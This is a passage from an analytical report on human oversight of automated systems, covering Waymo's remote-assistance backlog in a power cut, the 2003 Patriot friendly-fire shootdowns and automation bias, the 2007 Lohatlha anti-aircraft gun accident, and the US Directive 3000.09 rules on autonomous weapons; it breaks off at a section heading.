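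During a power cut, many cars request help at once. If each car sends five requests an hour, the fleet sends 15,000 and needs 125 assistants to answer them. Seventy assistants can answer 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 110 requests a minute. In a textbook queue, where new customers keep arriving however long the line is, the backlog would grow without limit.

In half an hour, though, this would put 3,300 requests in the queue from a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is impossible if a waiting car makes no further requests. The queue levels off once the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer, which happens at 8,400 / 5 = 1,680 cars. The other 1,320, or 44% of the fleet, would be standing still at any moment, and each stop would last more than nine minutes. To people on the street, this would look much like a fleet that had broken down, even though every car and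 assistant was working as intended.

The real power cut affected only one of Waymo's cities, and the company's own figures don't quite fit the simple picture. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a check of 30 seconds, the work would have come to 58 hours, and 70 assistants could have done it in 50 minutes. Since there was a backlog, either most of the requests came within a short peak, or each took far longer than 30 seconds, or only some of the staff were available. At five minutes each, the same 7,000 checks would have kept 70 people busy for more than eight hours. Long checks are plausible, because police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and a person needs time to make sense of such a scene on a screen. (The 7,000 also leaves out any car that stopped and never got across.)

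The formula also shows three ways a company can limit the backlog. It can hire more people, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It can take cars off the road, as Waymo did when it told its fleet to park. In the example, a fleet of 1,680 cars would have produced no lasting backlog. Or it can make the cars send fewer requests, which Waymo's update is meant to do.

Asking less often is the easiest solution, but it removes a human check in an unusual situation, when a check is most likely to be useful. Waymo can reply that its cars had dealt with thousands of dark signals, and that an assistant who confirms hundreds of them in a row may stop looking closely, a known danger for people who supervise weapons. That is a reasonable case for dropping the check at an ordinary dark junction, but a weaker one where a police officer is waving cars through or a fire engine is trying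 to pass. In such cases, a car that gets no answer within, say, a minute needs a fallback other than staying stopped in its lane. The obvious fallback is to pull over, provided the software can tell that nobody is under the car.

### Washington looks at remote assistance

On 3 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, sent 14 questions to Waymo and six other companies, including how often remote assistants intervene, where they work, how they qualify for the job and how long signals take to travel between them and the car (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If the companies published how often assistants intervene, outsiders could replace the guess in the calculation above. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's assistants are in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous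 vehicles*, 2026).

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo says they have done so only in training. The car can also reject a remote assistant's suggestion, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

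The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, doubts that the line is so clear. He argues that a person without a pedal can still count as a driver if the car depends on one further input from them. Under the levels of automation set by the engineering society SAE, a level 4 system drives without needing a human in the conditions it was built for, while a level 2 system needs a human to supervise it all the time. Koopman thinks one could argue that a Waymo car drops to level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. If so, the remote assistant is briefly its driver, and the rules for drivers might apply to them even if they work on another continent.

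His argument is stronger for some requests than for others. An assistant who tells a car that a road is closed is giving it information. But an assistant whose confirmation lets a waiting car enter a junction with no working traffic lights is making part of a driver's decision, even if the software can still refuse. Waymo also requires its assistants to hold driving licences, which suggests that their work has something to do with driving.

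Senator Markey's office announced that he was calling on NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill to strictly limit the use of remote operators. He argues in his report that a car with nobody inside to take over needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. A staffing standard would be a natural part of such a law, but a fixed ratio of assistants to cars would be a poor one, because the need for help varies so much that 70 people can be far too many on a quiet Sunday and far too few in a power cut. It would make more sense to require a company to show that it can either handle a city-wide surge in requests for help or clear its cars off the streets before the queue becomes unmanageable.

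### Who could stop the cars

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | Connected, but gave no input until the car had come to rest | Could release a car by answering its request, but fell behind |
| Company leadership | Refused to ground the fleet after 15 hours; paused it everywhere by day 25 | Told the fleet to park while the blackout continued |
| State regulator | Suspended the permits on day 22 | Could suspend permits, but that would not have cleared a street that evening |
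| Information needed | Where the woman was, and that the car had moved again | How many cars were waiting, and where |

Waymo's managers could act quickly because they could see the company's backlog, the stranded cars were on social media within hours, and parking the fleet for a night did little harm compared with leaving it in the way. Cruise's managers also knew the essential facts by the morning after the crash, but grounding the fleet would have weakened their claim to the press that a human driver was to blame. As at Figure, the people who raised the safety question did not have the authority to decide it.

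The DMV had that authority but depended on the company for the facts. Cruise had them by 3:45 a.m. on the first night, but the DMV did not get the complete video until ten days after the meeting. Getting the evidence sooner does not guarantee a quick decision, since NHTSA had the video on the first afternoon and did not open an investigation until 16 October. Even so, a permit could require the operator to send the complete recording of any crash with an injury to every agency that can ground the fleet, as soon as the car has uploaded it. In Cruise's case that would have been 2:14 a.m., before anyone at the company had watched it.

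## Air-defence weapons under human supervision: Patriot in 2003 and the Lohatlha gun in 2007

A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, whereas a Waymo car that got no answer from its remote assistant stood still. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, with trained soldiers at the controls both times. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground, and killed nine soldiers. The published evidence points to a broken part in a gun that its crew was working by hand, rather than to the computer fault suspected in early reports.

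### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin in which two soldiers sit side by side at screens. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks and displays a symbol for it. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise every shot, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. (US policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the extra review it requires for autonomous ones.)

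John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a wrong shot would have been a small concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

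When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the mode. The Army kept relying on it, gave its operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

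### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at just under 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them, sent a coded radio query, got no reply and launched.

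A friendly aircraft should answer that query automatically, using its IFF (identification friend or foe) device. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure would probably have disabled the encrypted mode as well as Mode 1.

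The battery's crew knew little about the air traffic around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

Programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the rules were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The board wanted much narrower rules, based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

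The battery's job was to stop missiles aimed at ground troops, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The crew followed those rules. The board listed eight groups of contributing factors, from the crew's training to the route the Tornado had been told to fly, and no individual is blamed in the published summary. British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause.

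### The F/A-18, ten days later

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected it too, and its crew concluded that they were the target. Each report made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

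The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how an order to prepare could lead to a launch, and because *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the same order from other sources.

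Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, but his account of that night relies on unnamed Army sources. They told him that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. One more menu tab would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could check. Riggs speaks of seconds but gives no number, and a precise timeline may be impossible because, he reports, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

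What the radar had detected is also unclear. In the official account, the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track where nothing was flying. The interceptor's own seeker then looked for a ballistic missile at the predicted place and found White's aircraft. The difference matters for prevention because better IFF, which would have saved the Tornado, cannot identify a track that no aircraft produced.

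According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. In December 2004 a spokeswoman for US Central Command, which ran the war, told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if Central Command rejected the board's recommendation. A reprimand would have been an administrative penalty, much less serious than the criminal liability that commanders can face for war crimes. It would also have punished the officer who gave the last order rather than the people who had chosen the automatic mode or cut the training.

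### Why the people on the loop did not stop the launches

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's conclusion without checking it and to overlook evidence against it. Careful, intelligent people can have it too. Someone who has watched a system get thousands of cases right has good reason to trust it, and may have no practice in spotting its mistakes.

Patriot encouraged this bias in several ways. The screen showed the crew the system's conclusion, a missile symbol, but they had to open a menu tab to see the speed that might have contradicted it. Crews would also probably die if they held fire and the symbol was right, whereas a wrong shot would harm someone they could not see. Long quiet shifts dull attention too. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed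 by one minute of panic".

A human check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the machine. The Tornado's crew was killed partly because the Patriot crew's check relied on evidence the computer had already used. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the soldiers queried the aircraft and got no reply, they took the silence as confirmation, although the same broken transponder had caused both missing replies.

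Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But some Patriot crews managed it. About 100 miles south of the battery that fired, another crew saw the symbol for White's flight leader change to a missile symbol and received an order to launch. According to Riggs's sources, its officers waited, looked at the flight data and held fire. They were farther from the supposed target and so had more time.

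The next day, the screens at the battery that had shot White down showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believe these tracks were friendly aircraft. The crew's training can hardly have changed overnight, so they probably held fire because of what had happened the day before. Such distrust would be dangerous in a real attack by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm operators who insist on checking every track.

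People who fire without a computer's advice also misidentify targets. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA argues that having a person make the final decision to fire is therefore a weak safeguard, and that people should exercise control earlier, when they plan an operation and have time to think. The Tornado case supports this, because narrower classification rules or a return route away from the Patriot batteries might have saved the aircraft without relying on two soldiers with a minute to decide. The southern battery that Riggs calls Alpha is a reason to keep the final human decision as well.

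### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If N is the number of friendly flights, f the fraction the system misreads as missiles, M the number of real missiles and d the fraction of those it detects, then

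share of alarms that are friendly = N·f / (N·f + M·d)

Suppose the system detects every real missile (d = 1) and misreads one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, producing 41 false alarms. If ten missiles arrive, 41 of the 51 alarms, or 80%, are friendly aircraft. An operator who has heard that the system classifies 99.9% of aircraft correctly may conclude that a missile symbol has a 99.9% chance of being correct, but in this example the chance is 20%.

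The table repeats the calculation for other values. Nine is the Board's figure. Fifteen adds the six missiles that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

| Friendly flights misread | False alarms | Friendly share, 9 missiles | 10 missiles | 15 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41 | 82% | 80% | 73% |
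| 0.01% | 4.1 | 31% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.005% | 2.05 | 19% | 17% | 12% |

The bottom row is close to what happened if one counts only the shots. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, and that rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, would look excellent in a test report. But two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, some from real aircraft and more from nothing. Even if there were only 200, alongside nine real missiles, 96% of missile symbols would have been false. The crews evidently dismissed nearly all the false tracks rather than firing at whatever the computer showed. According to Riggs's sources, they believed the false track on 2 April because it looked unlike any of the earlier ones.

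There were also more chances for a mistake than there were flights, because several batteries could track the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 batteries in the field, the possible sightings ran into the millions. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been 2.46 million sightings, and an error in one of every 100,000 would have caused about 25 false alarms.

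The base rate was probably even lower for the Tornado. In April 2003 Central Command gave Arms Control Today a list of Iraqi weapons that included ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, M is zero and every alarm of that type was false, however good the radar was.

A second radar can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 41 false alarms and nine real missiles, suppose that a second radar independently misreads one aircraft in a thousand. Both radars would misread the same aircraft only 0.041 times in the whole campaign, and less than 0.5% of confirmed alarms would be friendly aircraft. But if the cause of the first radar's errors also produces the same error in the second radar half the time, 20.5 false alarms would be confirmed, and about 70% of confirmed alarms would still be friendly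 aircraft. The operators on 2 April treated the reports from two batteries and the command centre as independent, but two radars of the same type, running the same software under the same interference, are unlikely to make independent errors.

### What changed after the shootdowns

The first remedy, putting launchers on standby, lasted ten days and contributed to the second shootdown. It added a human decision, but that decision depended on an ambiguous order. If an order will start an automatic launch, its wording should make that clear.

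The US Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign and so shot down no more aircraft, but this is weak evidence that the rule was good. Hawley notes that a battery often has too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

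The British remedies were narrower and dealt directly with the fault. Every aircraft was to exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off to check that its IFF worked, and engineers were to change the Tornado's cockpit warning to come on for any type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that this work was under way.

The US Defense Science Board asked for more operator control over Patriot, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a repair of Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. It also put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classification.

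The available evidence on whether this worked is discouraging. Hawley writes that training had not become much longer and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not go as scripted. Hawley had predicted the original failures, so he may be quick to see new ones, but he also led the Army's effort to make the operators more vigilant.

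Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes certifying AI weapons before the military buys them, so that buyers know under what conditions a system is likely to fail. Certification would help with faults that testers can find, but it would have done less about the false tracks of 2003. Soldiers told Riggs they had never seen such tracks before they operated in Kuwait. A battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, according to an internal Army briefing that Riggs quotes, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

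### The gun at Lohatlha

On the morning of 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a line at the South African Army's Combat Training Centre. Each had two 35 mm barrels and a crew of four. The defence minister described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). The soldiers were using live ammunition for the first time, against ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which the minister called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

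A single short burst could do this because the guns stood in a line. Once the gun had turned 90 degrees, it pointed straight along that line, with the other seven crews one behind another over the next 140 metres.

Reports of the burst vary widely. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the day after, relayed a story of hundreds of shells and an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun. The minister wrote that the burst lasted less than a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said an eighth of a second. An eighth of a second would mean at least 120 shots a second from one barrel, which is not credible for a gun of this size. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. The exercise had an experienced safety officer, but in every official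 version he had at most two seconds, too little time to get the crew to cease fire.

### A broken pin or a software fault

People immediately suspected the gun's computer. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into a software glitch, although the force's spokesman said it assumed the problem was mechanical. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quoted a critic who suspected that the army had taken shortcuts in testing upgrades to the gun in the 1990s. It was reasonable to suspect this of a computerised weapon, but the suspicion was not evidence of a fault.

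In January 2008 a board of inquiry led by a retired general blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the connection between the hand-drive selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways, had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. According to Engelbrecht, the police investigation also found a mechanical cause and ruled out software and negligence.

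The mechanical explanation is much stronger than the software one. The crew had set the gun to manual and was already firing when it turned, so the accident did not require a computer to fire the gun. The sheared pins in other guns are physical evidence of a mechanical fault, while nobody has published evidence of a software error. The force that turned the gun so fast remains unexplained. A broken selector might in principle have left a powered drive engaged, in which case an electrical or software fault could still have played a part. The board's full report might settle this, but the army did not release it.

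The gun's two modes limit sideways movement differently. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within boundaries that the crew enters into the computer beforehand. In manual mode, the crew aims at the target and clamps the barrels so that they cannot move sideways. The software boundaries did not apply that day, and the clamp evidently failed to hold the barrels.

Richard Young, who runs a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun should also have had end-stops, solid blocks that keep it from turning beyond a chosen arc. On this gun, they would also have disconnected the electrical and hydraulic systems. The information he had suggested that nobody had fitted them. Stops set ten degrees either side of the target would have left the crew an arc about 530 metres wide at a range of 1,500 metres, while keeping the barrels 80 degrees away from the next gun. Like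 the limiting devices on a factory robot, they would have worked whether the fault was in a pin or in the software.

Young was sure there had been negligence. His criticism is compatible with the board's finding on the cause, because the broken connection can explain why the gun turned, and missing end-stops can explain why it could turn as far as the next crew. But his criticism is hard to reconcile with the finding that nobody was negligent, unless the stops were in place and also failed. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records that the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald was still asking years later about the fixed pins that should have limited the firing area.

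The army stopped firing all its 35 mm guns while it looked for the cause, according to a parliamentary reply published by the People's Assembly. The board then recommended inspection and maintenance before any further training, a redesign for safer handling, and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. The inspections found sheared pins in about one gun in five. It is not publicly known whether the redesign went ahead or made the guns safer.

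A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the board found that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board's own report was apparently not released either. In January 2008 the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described opposition demands for its release. Lindiwe Sisulu, a later defence minister, confirmed that the report was complete but said that the head of the defence force would brief her on it in person if she asked. Other owners of the gun therefore knew as little as South Africa had before the accident, unless the army or the manufacturer warned them privately.

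## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its revision in 2026

US policy permits weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, as Patriot batteries could in 2003. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced an edition from November 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update and gave the department 90 days to issue it.

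The directive requires human judgment, but a commander can exercise that judgment before anyone switches the weapon on. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves every attack, though many people believe it does.

### What counts as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still search for targets, identify and rank them, time the shot and home in on its target. The distinction depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

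Just Security gives examples of both. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, but people had selected the final target groups on their screens. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably counts as autonomous because nobody has to select a particular radar.

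A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone sent to destroy the six tanks at a certain crossroads is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly a group must be bounded. The definition is clearer about types of target than this criticism suggests, but it does not specify how long a group counts as the same group, for example after its tanks scatter.

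Some autonomous weapons covered by the directive are "operator-supervised", which means that a person can step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. But officials may also approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after its launch.

The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed robots or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion may become the most important. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the Pentagon's Maven software detects and identifies objects in images and video for military commands. If an operator picks targets from a list drawn up by such software, the weapon that hits them counts as semi-autonomous, even if the operator has barely looked at the list.

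### Judgment without a fixed moment

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary doesn't define. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's environment. A commander who sends a drone against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea may have made all the necessary judgments before launch, but one who sends it into a town, where people come and go, would need to check again just before it fires.

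Statements about current practice probably add to the confusion over humans in the loop. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is the official's account of current practice, which the department could change without breaking the directive.

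The Pentagon is already considering such a change. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine for choosing targets without disclosing the revision publicly. The new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

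A person in the loop can also exercise very little judgment, as the Patriot crews did when they accepted a missile symbol without question. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes a minimum time for the operator to consider an engagement, since someone with less than a few seconds may merely approve what the system recommends. The group would exempt time-critical defences and let operational commanders waive the minimum. It would also make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous engagement an exception tailored to a mission. The directive sets no such default, although its approval process makes the autonomous route slower.

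### Limits in time and space, and the missing rule on lost links

Suppose the Army wants a tracked robot with a machine gun to guard a supply road. In the semi-autonomous version, the robot patrols by itself and marks armed people on a screen. An operator selects one, and the robot aims and fires. In the autonomous version, the operator activates the robot for two hours on one stretch of the road, and it fires at anyone it classifies as an enemy fighter. Both versions can have the same hardware.

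The directive requires either robot to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before it continues.

These limits matter because the risk of a mistake grows with the number of people the robot meets. If n civilians pass and the robot mistakes each of them for a fighter with probability p, independently of the others, then

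chance of at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 12 civilians an hour use the road and p is 1%, the robot meets 24 of them in two hours, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 21%. In a full day it meets 288, and the chance is about 94%. A longer stretch of road with more people on it also raises the chance. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a week's patrol across a whole district can still satisfy this requirement, though perhaps not the duty to minimise failures.

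The directive also does not require the boundary to work independently of the robot's main software. But it lists enemy jamming as a cause of failure, so designers have to account for jamming, which could make a robot misjudge its position.

The 2012 edition barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost communications. It mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

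Much of the old rule still follows from the definitions. If the Army intends the semi-autonomous robot to choose its own targets whenever the radio fails, the robot has an autonomous mode and needs the approvals for an autonomous weapon. If the robot does so because of a fault, testing should have caught the fault. But an engineer has to work this out from several paragraphs, whereas the 2012 edition stated it in one sentence.

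Losing the link affects the autonomous version less, because the robot does not need the operator to select targets and may carry on within its limits. It has to stop only if it cannot finish within those limits, because it has no way to get new instructions. This is partly why autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces whose enemies jam radio signals. But a commander who learns that a school bus is on the road may have no way to call the robot off.

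### Tests and controls

The directive requires testing under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole, and confirm that its autonomy software can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. Software changes made after the system passes its first operational tests also need testing, to ensure that they do not weaken a critical safety feature.

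The directive uses the idea of an operating state. The armed robot might have four: patrolling, tracking, waiting for approval and firing. A state transition matrix records which states can lead to which others. In the semi-autonomous version, the robot must wait for approval between tracking and firing. An update that let it go straight from tracking to firing would change one entry in the matrix and turn the robot into an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. This looks stricter than the EU's machinery rules, under which a planned update may not need a new assessment, but the Pentagon's own testing office decides how much extra testing each change needs.

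Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. The display must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the machine will take, and show the system's status. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display might have helped the officer who, by Hawley's account, ordered launchers to ready in 2003 without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

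The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It states that this does not mean getting the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is reasonable to make explicit, since every weapon carries some risk, but the text gives no figure for what is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

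### One robot, two routes through the review

The directive includes a flowchart that shows which weapons need approval from senior officials. The two versions of the guard robot would pass through it as follows.

| Question in the flowchart | Semi-autonomous robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it meant only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, semi-autonomous use only | No |
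| Is it a supervised weapon that engages only equipment, to defend a crewed platform or staffed base against fast or massed attacks? | Does not arise | No, it fires at people |
| Is it a supervised weapon that engages only equipment, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | Does not arise | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Does not arise | No, it has a machine gun |
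| Result | Ordinary procurement | Senior review before development and again before fielding |

The semi-autonomous robot is built to kill people, but it is exempt from senior review at the first question in the flowchart. Officials should document the reason for the exemption before formal development and again before fielding. The requirements for testing, training and a legal review still apply.

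Before formal development, the autonomous robot needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. These officials must verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. They also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the test plans, the plans for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

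In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers now need results instead of plans. Tests must have shown, for instance, that engineers can reprogram the robot quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the robot's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. If the reviewers refuse approval, the Army may not field the robot.

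"Formal development" starts fairly late. In a major programme it begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, and in other programmes it begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design and reduced the technical risk. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A company could therefore build a prototype of the autonomous robot, and the Army could test it on a range, before any of these officials had approved it.

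The approved robot has to go through both reviews again if its surroundings change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved, as might happen if the Army moved it from an empty desert road to a city. The same is true of substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. The directive also counts a robot with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon.

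The exemptions would cover the same gun if it stood on a base and shot down incoming drones under an operator's supervision. This is reasonable because a massed attack may leave no time to approve each shot, and a drone has nobody inside. But the exemption applies to "materiel" targets, and an aircraft is materiel even with a crew aboard. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down by mistake in 2003 had people in them. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the rules on testing and operator controls still apply.

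In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Any of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. An ordinary approval needs the agreement of three officials, so a waiver lets one of them bypass the objections of the other two if the Deputy Secretary agrees. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. The general duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, so Congress has evidently taken an interest in waivers.

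### A drone restricted by policy

Anduril's Altius drones show how much a weapon's classification under the directive depends on its intended use. According to Just Security, the 600 and 700 models can use the company's Lattice software to recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a swarm. They still count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides on each target. The evidence that they attack only with an operator's consent is Anduril's own description, and the practice may have changed since 2023.

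The directive has a safeguard against someone simply lifting this restriction. Combatant commanders, who run US military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. A commander would need the senior review or a waiver before letting the Altius choose and attack its own targets, even if the drone itself had not changed. The safeguard works only if the commander regards the change as significant. An operator who starts approving every target within half a second also removes most of the human judgment, but this would not trigger any approval process.

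Restrictions of this kind let the armed forces gain experience with a drone while an operator checks its choices, and record how often the operator rejects them. Those records would be useful evidence for a later review. But if they showed few rejections, a commander under pressure would be tempted to skip the operator, even though a low rejection rate can mean either that the drone is accurate or that the operator has stopped checking.

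### The order to update the directive

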